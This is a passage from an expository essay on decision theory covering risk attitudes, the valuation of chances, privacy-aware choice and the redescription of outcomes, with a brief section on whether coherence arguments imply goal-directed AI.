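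A deduction for risk like Weirich's removes this problem. The gamble has an expected utility of 4.8 and a risk-weighted value of 4.14. If we subtract the difference, 0.66, from the utility of every prize, the average is 4.14, as required. Moving the zero point of the utility scale doesn't change the deduction, and better prizes always keep a higher utility than worse ones. The agent also doesn't turn down free lottery tickets, since their risk-weighted value is never negative.

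But this repair also shows how much the answer depends on the rule. Pettigrew's agent and this one make the same choices among all the gambles, even though they value the results differently. Each rule gives a single answer, but the observer can't tell from the choices which rule to use.

Buchak also objects that decision theory should explain how an agent pursues ends, and that pairing a payoff with an option mixes the end with the means. *Buchak on risk and rationality III* answers with a case based on the work of Bernard Williams. It can be reasonable to think a death worse if I cause it than if someone else does, so the act can matter as well as the result. Pettigrew suggests judging such cases by starting from a reference outcome, here a death I didn't cause, and adjusting for the act. For money, the reference outcome is getting the sum for certain. This argument shows that someone could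 care about risk in itself, but a person who insists she wants only the money may still make the Allais choices.

### Valuing the chances

Stefánsson and Bradley put chances themselves among the things an agent may want. They use Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, in which agents have beliefs and desires about propositions. There is no separate list of acts, states and outcomes. The desirability of a proposition A is the average desirability of the ways it could be true, weighted by how likely each would be if A were true:

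V(A) = Σ V(Aᵢ) P(Aᵢ | A).

"The coin has an even chance of landing heads" and "I won, and my chance of winning was one in ten billion" are also propositions, so each has a desirability.

Decision theorists usually assume that the second half of that last proposition makes no difference. Stefánsson and Bradley call this assumption Chance Neutrality: once the agent knows the result, she shouldn't care what its chance was. They show that it leads directly to expected utility. Let C be the proposition that the prizes A₁, A₂ and so on have chances α₁, α₂ and so on.

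1. By Jeffrey's formula, V(C) = Σ V(Aᵢ and C) P(Aᵢ | C).
2. David Lewis's Principal Principle requires the agent to match her degrees of belief to the chances she knows, so P(Aᵢ | C) = αᵢ.
3. By Chance Neutrality, V(Aᵢ and C) = V(Aᵢ).

Therefore V(C) = Σ αᵢ V(Aᵢ), which is von Neumann and Morgenstern's formula. Anyone who rejects the formula must give up one of the two principles. Stefánsson and Bradley use Rabin's theorem to argue that rational people need not follow the formula. They drop Chance Neutrality and keep Lewis's principle, because an agent who violates Lewis's principle may choose a 20% chance of a prize over a 30% chance of the same prize.

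One of their examples is a mountaineer who doesn't want to die but thinks a climb worthless if it carries no danger. A defender of Chance Neutrality might say that the mountaineer values danger only as a means to excitement. They reply that she wouldn't value a simulated climb nearly as much, even if it were just as exciting.

Stefánsson and Bradley think that including chances in the outcomes doesn't make decision theory trivial, because it is a narrower redescription than letting outcomes include anything at all. It still leaves the observer a lot of freedom in assigning utilities. If the payoffs have utilities of 0, 1 and 2, the agent turns down the 500 option in the first pair only if its expected utility falls by more than 0.09. Her refusal could mean that the gamble's chances lower the utility of every result by just over 0.09, or that they matter to her only if she gets nothing, in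 which case that result must have a utility below −9.

Mongin and Baccelli (2020), in *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes*, object that preferences determine beliefs and desires less precisely in Jeffrey's framework than in Savage's. Suppose an agent thinks sun and rain equally likely and gives them desirabilities of 1 and −1. Her preferences would be the same if she thought sun three times as likely as rain and gave them desirabilities of 2/3 and −2. Mongin and Baccelli discuss a remedy that adds the agent's judgements about which propositions are more probable, but beliefs are then no longer derived from preferences alone. The Principal Principle also helps when the agent knows the chances. If she knows that sun has a chance of one half, the principle rules out the second description.

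### Must a rational agent value each state separately?

Defenders of expected utility can also narrow the observer's options by arguing that rationality requires the sure-thing principle. If it does, the observer can reject Buchak's theory at the start and look for different outcomes instead.

Peter Hammond argues for this requirement by considering what happens when news arrives before the choice. In the first Allais pair, Buchak's agent plans to take the 100 option. If she first learns that the ball is one of the first eleven, she must choose between a sure 100, worth 1, and a 10/11 chance of 500, worth (10/11)² × 2 = 1.65, so she gambles. Judged from the start, this amounts to taking the 500 option, which she had ranked lower. She would therefore give up something to bind herself in advance, which would leave her worse off than simply keeping to her plan.

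Johanna Thoma argues in *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) that an agent whose series of choices leads to a sure loss isn't necessarily irrational. How we should judge the loss depends on whether her attitudes to gambles are among her ends or only guide her in pursuing good outcomes. If they are among her ends, each choice gets her the gamble she values most at the time, and we have no neutral standard by which to call the series a failure. If only outcomes matter to her, the sure loss is a failure, but she can avoid it by sticking to her plan, without changing her preferences. Thoma doesn't choose between these views, though she warns that on the first we can't defend even the least controversial principles of choice under uncertainty.

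An agent who sticks to her plan takes the 100 after the news if she started from the first pair, but gambles after the same news if she started from the second. An observer who arrives at that point sees her make opposite choices from what looks like the same menu. To explain them, he has to record what might have happened earlier.

### What the same choices reveal

Suppose the observer sees the Allais choices and already knows that the sure payoffs have utilities of 0, 1 and 2. He will infer different things about the first pair depending on which account he accepts.

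| Account | Why she turns down the 500 option | Utility of winning 500 with it |
|---|---|---|
| Buchak's | She gives extra weight to the worse results | 2 |
| Weirich's, with the cost taken from Buchak's formula | Running the risk costs her 0.10 whatever happens | 1.90 |
| Pettigrew's | The option changes what each payoff is worth | 0.20 |
| Stefánsson and Bradley's | She dislikes having those chances | Not fixed by her choices |

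All four accounts give sure sums of money the same utilities, so their differences don't matter to someone dividing such sums. The differences do matter a great deal for judging how well off a gambler is after she wins. Pettigrew's figure of 0.20 is lower than the utility of a sure 100, yet nobody would expect a winner to trade her 500 for 100. The figure makes more sense as part of a calculation about the gamble than as a measure of how much she likes winning.

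Other kinds of choice could distinguish between some of the accounts. Buchak's agent has one risk function for everything, so an observer who has measured it with money, and has separately measured her utility for health, can predict her choices between medical treatments. Stefánsson and Bradley see no good reason why people should value chances of health as they value chances of money. If the prediction failed, that would count against a single risk function.

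Unknown odds provide another test. Daniel Ellsberg imagined an urn that holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". Buchak's theory doesn't allow this, because the first preference implies that the agent thinks red is more probable than black, and the second implies the opposite. Bradley has shown that an agent can have both preferences if chances have diminishing marginal value. Suppose a chance q of the prize is worth √q, and the agent thinks it equally likely that the 60 balls are all black or all yellow. Betting on red is then worth √(1/3) ≈ 0.58, and betting on black is worth the average of √(2/3) and 0, or about 0.41. Betting on "black or yellow" is worth √(2/3) ≈ 0.82, and betting on "red or yellow" is worth the average of √(1/3) and 1,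 or about 0.79.

However, the square root also makes her favor ordinary risks, since an even chance of the prize is worth 0.71 of the prize to her. Replacing it with q², which produced the Allais choices, reverses both of her preferences about the urn. To explain someone with both Allais's and Ellsberg's preferences, an observer therefore needs a more complicated account of how she values chances than either function provides.

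## When does redescribing outcomes make every choice pattern rationalisable?

If an observer may add whatever he likes to the outcomes, including regret, risk, chances and manners, no choices can prove him wrong. The proof takes only a few lines.

Redescribing outcomes can rationalise any record in which the agent picks at least one option from every menu. The observer replaces each option x on a menu A with the enlarged outcome "x from A", and gives it a utility of 1 if the agent picked x from A and 0 if she didn't. On every menu, what she picked then has a higher utility than the rest, so the function fits the whole record. No outcome needs a utility of 1 on one menu and 0 on another, because "x from A" appears only on A. Contraction consistency can't fail either, because no labelled menu lies inside another. If the agent sees the same menu twice and picks differently, the observer can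 add the date to the label.

Sen's diner took the small piece of cake from a plate of two and the medium piece from a plate of three. The observer labels each piece by its plate, then gives the two she chose a utility of 1 and the other three a utility of 0. He could have fitted any of the six ways to choose one piece from each plate equally well. If the host adds an extra-large piece, the function makes no prediction, because the observer has not yet assigned utilities to the four new outcomes. The explanation based on manners predicts that she will take the large piece, now the second-largest, and that prediction could be wrong.

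The observer often needs far fewer labels than this. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, discusses an example of the philosopher John Broome's. Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, and rather go mountaineering than stay at home. This is a cycle, but Maurice explains that turning down the mountains to stay at home would make him look like a coward, whereas turning down Rome would not. If we split staying at home into two outcomes, his choices fit this ranking:

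1. staying at home after turning down Rome
2. visiting Rome
3. going mountaineering
4. staying at home after turning down the mountains

That one split would have made any answers fit. The three questions can be answered in eight ways, two of which form cycles over the original options. Once there are two ways of staying at home, the questions link the outcomes in a chain that never returns to its start, so no set of answers can form a cycle. Broome worries that if we may always split outcomes like this, requiring preferences to be transitive (free of cycles) no longer rules anything out. Mamou calls this the emptiness problem.

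### Lotteries and purchases

For gambles, the observer can label each prize with the lottery that paid it. Suppose the agent ranks some lotteries in any order, and let V(L) be a number that is larger the higher she ranks lottery L. If every prize in L has utility V(L), the expected utility of L is also V(L), so the agent maximises expected utility.

In the Allais problem, this means the observer gives every prize of the 100 option in the first pair a utility of 1 and every prize of the 500 option a utility of 0, then swaps these utilities in the second pair. This fits the Allais choices, but the same method could fit the other three ways of choosing from the two pairs, or a preference for nothing for certain over 100 for certain. If the agent's choices among lotteries form a cycle, the observer can fit them by also adding the menu to each outcome's label.

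Requiring that a larger prize from a given lottery always be better doesn't rule out any additional choice patterns. The observer can give a prize of x from lottery L a utility of V(L) plus x minus the average payoff of L. Larger prizes from L then have higher utilities, but x minus the average payoff has a mean of zero, so the expected utility of L is still V(L).

The agent's beliefs also can't be inferred from her choices. If all the prizes in a lottery have the same utility, the lottery's expected utility is the same whatever their probabilities. The observer can therefore attribute any probabilities to her, which was part of Buchak's objection to pairing payoffs with options.

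For purchases, the observer can label each good with its price. The fruit shopper who violated GARP bought three pears at 2 each, then three apples at 2 each after the prices were swapped. If a pear at 2 and a pear at 1 are different goods, her utility can be the total amount she spends. She spent her full budget of 6 each week, so no affordable bundle had a higher utility.

This function fits any record of purchases, if we take each week's budget to be what the shopper spent. Every extra piece of fruit costs something, so the function also satisfies the assumption that more is better, which ruled out the constant utility function earlier. The label isn't absurd, since some people do buy expensive things because they are expensive, but the function fits bargain hunters equally well.

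### An agent who knows that someone is watching

A utility function based on menu labels can rationalise any choice pattern, but it isn't a plausible description of what someone wants. The desire for privacy is an ordinary motive that can have the same effect. Cummings, Echenique and Wierman (2014), in *The Empirical Implications of Privacy-Aware Choice*, consider Alice, who chooses between political blogs while a company or government agency watches. She may prefer blog a but read b to hide that preference from the observer.

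In their model, Alice believes that if she picks x from a menu, the observer will conclude that she prefers x to everything else on it. She therefore has preferences over pairs of an option and the information that choosing it reveals. At first, the only restriction is that she always prefers to reveal less. Given the same blog, she would rather reveal one comparison than reveal that comparison and another.

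Cummings and colleagues prove that any record of choices fits some preference that satisfies this restriction. If a menu has three blogs, Alice reveals two comparisons whichever she picks, so her wish to reveal less gives her no reason to pick one over another. The information she reveals also identifies the menu, since "Alice prefers c to a and to b" can only come from picking c from {a, b, c}. The same pair of option and information therefore never appears on two menus.

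The second restriction is separability. If Alice prefers blog a to blog b when both would reveal the same information, she must prefer a to b whatever that information is. This gives her a definite ranking of the blogs themselves, which is what the observer wants to know. But any record of choices is still consistent with separability, whatever the ranking of the blogs, even though the requirement sounds strong.

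A simple scoring rule shows why. Give each blog a small number for how much Alice likes it, such as 0.3 for a, 0.2 for b and 0.1 for c. Each comparison that she reveals costs her 1. Finally, reduce the cost by 0.5 for whatever information she actually revealed on each menu. If she picked c from all three, her scores are:

| Blog | How much she likes it | What picking it reveals | Cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
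| a | 0.3 | She prefers a to b and c | 2 | −1.7 |
| b | 0.2 | She prefers b to a and c | 2 | −1.8 |
| c | 0.1 | She prefers c to a and b | 1.5 | −1.4 |

She picks c although she likes it least. She always prefers to reveal less, because an extra comparison adds a penalty of 1 and the reduction is only 0.5. Separability holds too, since any two blogs that revealed the same information would carry the same penalty, and she would pick the one she liked more. The observer could reverse the numbers in the second column, or change her choice and move the reduction to another row, and the rule would still work. So he learns nothing about which blog she likes, even if he designs the menus himself.

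Alice might also worry that inconsistent choices will reveal that she is hiding something. An observer who knows that she cares about privacy might work out that she is avoiding blog a, which she may also want to hide. Cummings and colleagues extend the model to agents who reason this way through any number of steps, and get the same result each time. They also suggest that this gives companies and governments a reason to watch people secretly, since Alice picks the blog she likes most if she doesn't know that anyone is watching.

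The same motive could explain some odd behaviour in shops. Someone might choose a simple camera over an intermediate one, but buy the intermediate one when the shop also offers an advanced model, because she doesn't want to look incapable of using a complicated camera. As Cummings and colleagues say, such explanations may not be very useful, because we could explain anything this way.

### A theory of privacy that can fail

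Cummings and colleagues get a theory that choices can refute by assuming that Alice incurs a separate penalty for each option she turns down. Picking x is worth u(x), minus a penalty v(x,y) for every other option y on the menu. The penalty can't be negative, and it reflects how much she minds the observer learning that she prefers x to y.

No such u and v fit these six choices from four options:

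| Choice without y | Choice when y is added | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| z from {x, z} | x from {x, y, z} | v(z,y) > v(x,y) |
| w from {w, z} | z from {w, y, z} | v(w,y) > v(z,y) |
| x from {x, w} | w from {x, y, w} | v(x,y) > v(w,y) |

To derive the first row, write out what each choice means:

u(z) − v(z,x) > u(x) − v(x,z)

u(x) − v(x,z) − v(x,y) > u(z) − v(z,x) − v(z,y).

If we add the two inequalities, everything cancels except −v(x,y) > −v(z,y), so v(z,y) must be larger than v(x,y). In other words, adding y made Alice switch from z to x, so she must mind being seen to prefer z to y more than she minds being seen to prefer x to y. The other two rows follow in the same way. Together, they require

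v(x,y) > v(w,y) > v(z,y) > v(x,y),

which is impossible.

In the new theory, the penalty v(z,y) is the same on every menu that contains both z and y, so one choice limits how the observer can explain another. Adding separate terms for the blog and the information isn't enough to impose such limits, because the scoring rule that fitted everything also added them. That rule assigned a single value to everything Alice revealed, which depended on the entire menu.

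When every menu has only two options, each penalty matters on just one menu, so the theory again fits any pattern of choices. For example, it fits Maurice's cycle if all three options have the same u and, on each menu, the option he rejected carries a penalty of 1 and the one he chose carries none. His choices then maximise u minus the penalty.

To test the theory on a larger record, the observer can write one inequality for each option Alice turned down on each menu, then check by computer whether any u and v satisfy them all. Cummings and colleagues warn that the full test is impractically large, which is true if the record covers every possible menu, since 20 options make over a million menus. A record of a few hundred choices is much easier to check.

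They also suggest estimating the theory from Alice's choices. But we can't learn anything about u from her observed choices, even when they fit the theory perfectly. Suppose Alice values blog c by 2 more than we thought, but her penalty for being seen to turn it down is 2 smaller. On a menu with c, picking c is now worth 2 more, but so is picking anything else, because turning down c is penalised by 2 less. On a menu without c, nothing changes. Her choices would therefore be the same in both cases. If this makes a penalty negative, we can add the same amount to all the penalties, which lowers every option on a menu equally and so doesn't change her choices.

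Here are two versions of Alice who make the same choices:

| | Likes a best | Likes c best |
|---|---|---|
| How much she likes a, b and c | 2, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 2 |
| Penalties for turning down a, b and c | 0, 0, 0 | 4, 2, 0 |
| Values on the menu {a, b} | 2, 1 | −2, −3 |
| Values on the menu {a, c} | 2, 0 | 0, −2 |
| Values on the menu {b, c} | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Values on the menu {a, b, c} | 2, 1, 0 | −2, −3, −4 |

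The first Alice doesn't care about privacy, while the second picks a because she hates being seen to turn it down. Even the gaps between the values are the same on every menu. The theory is testable, but no number of observed choices would identify u. The observer would need other evidence, such as what Alice reads when she thinks nobody is watching.

### Why outcomes have to recur

If the observer can assign any utilities to the enlarged outcomes, choices can contradict expected utility only if the same enlarged outcome appears in more than one option. Those options can be on the same menu. The mother with one treat violates expected utility on a single menu because "Abbie gets it" is a sure result of one option and a possible result of another. Adding how the child was chosen to the description of the outcome removes this repetition, so her choice no longer violates expected utility.

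Having the same outcome appear in more than one choice may not be enough to rule out any pattern of answers. After we split staying at home into separate outcomes, Rome and the mountains each still appear in two of Maurice's choices, but every pattern of answers fits some ranking. When each choice is between two certain outcomes, we can draw a line connecting them. If the lines don't form a closed loop, a ranking always exists. To test Maurice's explanation, an observer therefore has to find another choice that closes the loop without using the outcome he split.

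For instance, suppose Maurice can also visit his sister. He would rather visit her than go to Rome, rather go mountaineering than visit her, and rather go to Rome than go mountaineering. The cowardice of staying at home can't explain this cycle. The observer could split another outcome, but would need a new reason for the split.

### Whole histories as outcomes

Researchers have had a similar argument about AI systems. Some argue that a highly capable system would avoid inconsistent choices, would therefore maximise expected utility, and would be dangerous if it wanted something different from what people want. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that any behaviour maximises some utility function. For example, a robot that only twitches maximises a function that assigns 1 to whatever the robot does after each complete history of the world so far, and 0 to anything else it might have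 done. Yet the robot doesn't seem to be pursuing a goal. Shah later agreed that calling something a maximiser isn't vacuous if we know how it would behave in other circumstances. But a list of what the robot would do after every possible history isn't enough, because each pair of a history and an action still appears only once. The observer needs choices in which several options could lead to the same complete history, such as choices between different chances of bringing it about.

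In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez accepts that every system maximises something, but argues that Shah's utility function is useless for prediction because we must know what the robot does before we can write it down. A program that repeatedly prints "twitch" would predict the robot just as well as one that models the whole world and works out which twitch has the highest utility, and it would be much shorter. Fernandez suggests that a system pursues goals if treating it as a maximiser is the best way to predict it. Shah thought this was a good account of why things seem to have goals, but a poor reason to worry about them, because many people find it easiest to predict their laptops that way.

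Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues that a system can look consistent from outside without being so. She imagines an assistant that signs you up for a gym at $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership with morning classes, then saves $1 by agreeing that you will go only in the evenings. You now pay $6 for less than you had at $5. Some utility function fits these choices, since the assistant might have wanted exactly that sequence of deals. But if it actually wants you to have a good membership and more money, and weighs these differently each time, it has a reason to change. On this view, a system's internal workings limit which utility functions an observer can attribute to it, although Grace admits that it isn't obvious what inside a system counts as a preference.

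### Options that nobody can offer

An observer may find the right enlarged outcomes and still be unable to measure their utilities, as with the mother and the gambler who hated shortfalls. When the outcomes include the menu, he has this problem because any offer he makes is a new menu. If he offers the diner a choice between the small piece and a lottery, she can no longer get "the small piece from a plate of two". She can only get the small piece from the new menu, which is a different outcome if she cares about what else was on offer.

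Savage's theory has the same problem, because two of its requirements are hard to meet together. Bradley and Stefánsson (2015) point out in *Counterfactual Desirability* that outcomes must specify everything that matters to the agent, so that their utilities don't depend on the state of the world. But Savage's method of assigning utilities also needs constant acts, which give the same outcome in every state. The more detail an outcome includes about how it came about, the harder it is to imagine an act that guarantees it.

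In the Allais problem, regret was supposed to make the outcome "nothing, after a missed sure gain" very bad. An agent can be certain of getting this outcome only if she turns down a sure gain for a sure nothing. She would then be throwing money away rather than losing a gamble, and she might feel quite differently about that. The theory also needs her to compare this outcome with "nothing, with no sure gain missed". No menu can offer both, because a menu either includes a sure gain or doesn't.

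One solution is Jeffrey's theory, in which an agent has preferences over propositions. She can say how much she would dislike learning that she had got nothing after missing a sure gain, even if nobody could give her that outcome for certain. Bradley and Stefánsson add propositions about what would have happened if she had chosen differently, so that her preferences can cover those too. In Jeffrey's theory, an option's value also doesn't depend on how finely we describe its possible results, so the observer can start without a complete list of everything that matters. But he now needs to know the agent's preferences between pieces of news, and she can't reveal many of these preferences by choosing.

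Impossible comparisons also explain how an axiom can constrain preferences without ruling out any choices. Maurice's ranking contains four outcomes, which make six pairs, but he can actually choose between only three of these pairs: home and Rome, Rome and the mountains, and the mountains and home. The ranking also implies that he prefers staying at home after turning down Rome to staying at home after turning down the mountains, but nobody can offer him that choice. Whatever he chooses in the three real cases, some set of preferences over the other three pairs will make all six preferences transitive.

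In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), Broome uses this against people who think that no single preference is irrational but some patterns of preferences are. In a passage that Mamou quotes, he argues that they must allow any pattern of practical preferences (preferences that someone might have to act on). To avoid this, they would have to accept that rationality sometimes forbids us to distinguish between outcomes or to prefer one to another.

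The philosopher James Dreier suggested in 1996 that we could ask Maurice about the impossible choices instead, such as whether he would rather stay at home after turning down Rome than go mountaineering. If he would, and if he cares about what he turned down, Dreier considers his three choices rational. Dreier does not consider them rational if Maurice hadn't noticed the cycle, or had noticed it and didn't care.

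Mamou objects that this question can be about the wrong option. Mauricette makes the same three choices as Maurice, but for a different reason. She loves Rome, but being there makes her homesick when she knows she could have stayed at home. In her case, we should split Rome into two outcomes. She would rather go mountaineering than stay at home whatever else she had turned down, so she fails Dreier's test, even though her choices make as much sense as Maurice's. The observer could ask about every option instead of just one, but Mamou thinks it implausible that people must make so many imaginary comparisons to count as rational.

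When outcomes are redescribed to include the option turned down, there are many pairs of outcomes that an agent can never choose between. Suppose she chooses between pairs drawn from three options. Each option then comes in two versions, one for each alternative she could have turned down. The six versions make 15 pairs, but she can choose between only three of those pairs. With ten options, there are 90 versions and 4,005 pairs, of which she can choose between only 45.

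Even one answer can be informative, though. If Maurice says he doesn't care which trip he turned down, the two ways of staying at home must have the same utility, so no ranking fits his three choices.

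## Which redescriptions of outcomes are legitimate?

In 1975, Amos Tversky considered the reply that regret explains the Allais choices and complained that, without constraints, we can always interpret the outcomes so that the choices satisfy the axioms. Decision theory then becomes "empty from both descriptive and normative standpoints" (quoted by Baccelli and Mongin). Because any choice would satisfy the axioms, the theory could neither describe how people choose nor guide them. Still, a ban on redescription would go too far, because some diners really do care about being polite. In 1979, the decision theorists MacCrimmon and Larsson called for a balance between redefining outcomes to avoid a violation and letting the violation stand.

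### Three proposed limits

Philosophers have mostly looked for a rule that tells us when two outcomes are different. Buchak's 2013 book sorts their proposals into three:

- Broome treats two outcomes as different if and only if some difference between them would justify preferring one to the other.
- Dreier does so if and only if the agent actually prefers one to the other.
- Philip Pettit does so if and only if they differ in properties that the agent wants or dislikes.

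Maurice prefers home to Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to home. In *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović 2024), cities bore him and mountains frighten him, but he thinks it cowardly to stay at home when he could have gone mountaineering. All three rules let us split staying at home into two outcomes, one where he turned down Rome and one where he turned down mountaineering. If cowardice makes staying at home worse, it is rational to prefer staying at home without it. Maurice does prefer this, and cowardice is a property he dislikes.

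The rules lead to different results for other people. Suppose someone makes Maurice's three choices but doesn't care what he turned down. Broome's rule still lets the observer split staying at home into two outcomes, because cowardice would be a good reason to distinguish them. Dreier objects that this person's choices aren't rational just because someone else could have had a reason for them. If the mountains are replaced with Milan, an agent might make the same three choices because he hates staying at home after turning down a trip to any place whose name begins with "M". Staying at home is then two outcomes under Dreier's rule, but presumably one under Broome's.

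An observer who wants to know what an agent values has good reason to prefer Dreier's rule, as Baccelli and Mongin do. They would use Broome's only when the reason for a choice is obvious and asking about it is impractical or unnecessary, as with the guest who refuses tea after hearing about the cocaine. But they note that Dreier's rule can be hard to apply. The observer must find out whether the agent both notices a distinction and cares about it, since a diner may know what politeness demands and ignore it. Someone who makes the Allais choices may say that she would have regretted gambling, but this is too vague to show which outcomes should include regret.

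Pettit's rule comes from his view that people want things for their properties. Mamou gives the example of John, who wants to see a film but knows that going out will disappoint his mother. The outing has one property that John wants and another that he doesn't. Pettit concludes that decision theory depends on everyday psychology to determine which outcomes are the same.

Baccelli and Mongin doubt that Pettit's rule differs from Dreier's, since the properties people want are their reasons for preferring one outcome to another. But the rules can give different results when properties cancel out. Suppose Maurice enjoys the relief of having escaped the mountains, and this exactly makes up for his shame. He is then indifferent between the two ways of staying at home, so there is one outcome under Dreier's rule and two under Pettit's. Both ways have the same utility, but only an observer using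 Pettit's description would expect a change if Maurice stopped feeling ashamed.

### Does reason ever require indifference?

Broome also states his limit in another form, which has the same effect. The observer may distinguish outcomes as finely as he likes, but a rational agent must be indifferent between them unless they differ in a way that justifies a preference. If a dislike of the letter "M" doesn't justify a preference, the Milan traveller must be indifferent between his two ways of staying at home. He therefore can't rank one of them above both Rome and Milan and the other below both, as his choices require.

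Broome's argument against moderate Humeans, described earlier, rests on such requirements. These Humeans follow David Hume in holding that no preference is unreasonable in itself, but they require an agent's preferences to be consistent with each other. Broome replies that consistency can rule out choices only if some differences between outcomes don't justify a preference. Anyone who says that a difference doesn't justify a preference is criticising a single preference on its own, which a Humean can't do.

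If we accept requirements of indifference, we need a way to identify them. Broome proposes that a difference between outcomes justifies a preference if it makes one outcome better than the other. Filipović tests this with another version of Maurice, who isn't worried about cowardice. If he stayed at home, he would watch a documentary about mountains and feel silly after turning down a chance to climb one. By Broome's criterion, feeling silly justifies his preference if it makes his evening worse. Filipović argues that we can't settle whether it does without first deciding whether it is rational for Maurice to care about what he turned down, which is what we were trying to find out.

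Standards of cowardice also vary from place to place, so two people could make the same choices for the same reasons and yet, under Broome's rule, one might count as rational and the other as irrational. That may be acceptable in a theory of how people should live, but it is awkward for an observer, who would have to attribute different outcomes to two people who want the same things.

Baccelli and Mongin think "rational" is ambiguous in Broome's rule. It could mean that politeness is an appropriate attitude at tea, or only that the diner's choices make sense given that she is polite. They recommend the second, weaker meaning because decision theory mostly deals with consistency. But the Milan traveller's choices also make sense given his dislike of the letter "M", so the weaker rule would exclude almost nothing.

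### Replies on behalf of Humeans

In *Rational preference* (1996), Dreier writes that Humeanism has "very strong attractions". He tries to keep consistency from becoming empty without adding requirements of indifference. To do this, he asks what Maurice would prefer in choices that nobody can offer him, as described earlier, and applies transitivity to those preferences too.

Mamou objects that someone can pass this test for the wrong reason. Alanis makes the same three choices as Maurice because Rome makes her homesick when she could have stayed at home. She also happens to pass Dreier's test, since she would rather stay at home after turning down Rome than go mountaineering. But her choices form a cycle only because of how she feels about Rome, so the observer would be wrong to split staying at home into two outcomes.

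Filipović thinks Dreier's test is too easy to pass. His example is Herb, an investor whose only aim is a higher return. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat. He hates the idea of buying Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen, but likes it when the alternative is Renault. We can make his preferences transitive by splitting Fiat into two outcomes, and he may well give all the hypothetical answers Dreier requires. Filipović takes this to show that Dreier's theory can't rule out even obviously circular preferences.

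I think this example combines two different investors. The first cares only about his return, so Fiat shares are worth the same to him whatever else was on offer, unless he believes that the alternative affects how much they will pay. That belief is false, and Hume allowed that a preference based on a false judgement could be unreasonable. The second hates owning Fiat when he could have had Volkswagen, even if avoiding it costs him money. This preference is odd, but a Humean should accept it. An observer could tell the two apart by convincing Herb that Fiat's return doesn't depend on the alternative, since only the first would then have a reason to change his choices.

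Mamou replies that decision theory already assumes a description that includes everything relevant to the agent. An agent can't escape a charge of inconsistency by adding details afterwards, because anything she cared about should have been included from the start. A separate theory is needed to determine whether the description is correct. Mamou argues that if decision theory also had to do this, we couldn't tell whether an apparent violation came from the agent's preferences or from a bad description.

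Filipović replies that this still doesn't exclude Herb, who can say that the alternative was relevant to him all along. More generally, he argues that any limit based on the agent's own interests will be too permissive, because those interests determine both which outcomes we distinguish and how the agent ranks them. If she ranks an outcome in two different places, she must have had some reason to, and we can use that reason to split it into two outcomes. This is a serious problem if her choices are our only evidence about her interests, but less serious if we learn what she cares about before she chooses, because her choices might then conflict with what we learned.

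Filipović suggests giving up finer descriptions and accepting that rationality requires transitivity only in some domains. Maurice could then have cyclic preferences and still be rational, but an observer could no longer represent Maurice's choices with a utility function over the three options.

### The case for no limit

According to Schwarz, in *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*, much of this dispute is about words. Economists use "utility" for a function of material goods. Philosophers usually want a general account of how to pursue goals in light of one's information, and they use the word to cover everything the agent ultimately cares about. On the philosophers' usage, an outcome might be everything that would be true if the agent chose a certain act, so including regret or politeness needs no justification. Schwarz thinks we shouldn't treat a list of goods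 as the correct description by default.

Schwarz rejects Broome's rule because of what it implies about people with unreasonable desires. Suppose reason requires indifference between x and y, but an agent prefers x and would pay to get it. If her utility function must give x and y the same value, she violates expected utility theory when she pays. Schwarz thinks it is more accurate to say that she is doing what she should, given what she wants, but that her desire is unreasonable.

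This seems right to me as a description of the agent. It also means accepting, as Schwarz does, the first half of Tversky's complaint, that any behaviour fits the philosophers' theory. The theory can still give advice, since someone who wants a cup of tea and knows where to find one may fail to get it. But we can say that she has failed only if we have some way of knowing that she wants tea other than seeing her get it. An observer who accepts Schwarz's view therefore needs independent evidence of what the agent cares about, rather than a rule about outcomes.

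### Changing the choice instead of the outcomes

When someone violates an axiom, we could also conclude that she made a mistake, as Savage concluded about himself. Over lunch at a symposium in Paris in May 1952, Allais asked him to make the two choices. Savage chose the 100 option and then the 500 option, which violated his own theory. He later changed his mind about the second choice.

Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020), in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, reconstruct how he did it. Savage imagined that a numbered ticket would settle each gamble, as the numbered balls did in the earlier table, with prizes of $500,000 and $2,500,000. In terms of the balls, he reasoned as follows:

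1. If one of balls 12–100 comes up, it doesn't matter in either pair which option I chose.
2. I should therefore think only about balls 1–11. In both pairs, I am choosing between $500,000 for certain and ten chances in eleven of $2,500,000.
3. I would rather have the $500,000.
4. So I should take the 100 option in both pairs.

Savage wrote that he had corrected an error, although he still felt drawn to his original choice. *On rereading Savage* (2021) takes the episode as a sign that the axioms have normative value, because they can correct our preferences.

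Dietrich and colleagues find nothing wrong with Savage's reasoning itself. He thinks about the gambles, and each step seems right to him, so he doesn't need to argue that an axiom requires him to prefer the 100 option. But Dietrich and colleagues deny that this supports behavioural economists who want to identify and correct other people's errors. Allais's version of the second pair prompts people to compare a 90% chance of nothing with an 89% chance, while the table prompts them to compare a 1% chance with no chance. Savage never explains why the second comparison is the correct one. Finding an inconsistency also doesn't settle which choice to change. Someone who preferred the ten chances in eleven could have kept her second choice and changed her first.

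Savage's first step also depends on how he described the outcomes. If he cared about disappointment, then when ball 50 came up, it would matter which option he had chosen, because $500,000 would be slightly less than he expected from the 500 option and exactly what he expected from the 100 option. He could have rejected the step for that reason, but he accepted it. An observer who explained his lunchtime choices by adding disappointment to the outcomes would attribute to him a concern he set aside on reflection. If another person rejected the step, the same redescription would be reasonable.

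Savage compared his error to that of a man buying a car for $2,134.56, who is tempted to add a radio because the new total of $2,228.41 seems hardly higher. Then he realises that if he already had the car, he would never pay $93.85 for a radio. We could make his two attitudes consistent by saying that he values "a radio bought with a car" more than "a radio bought separately", but he regards the purchase as a mistake.

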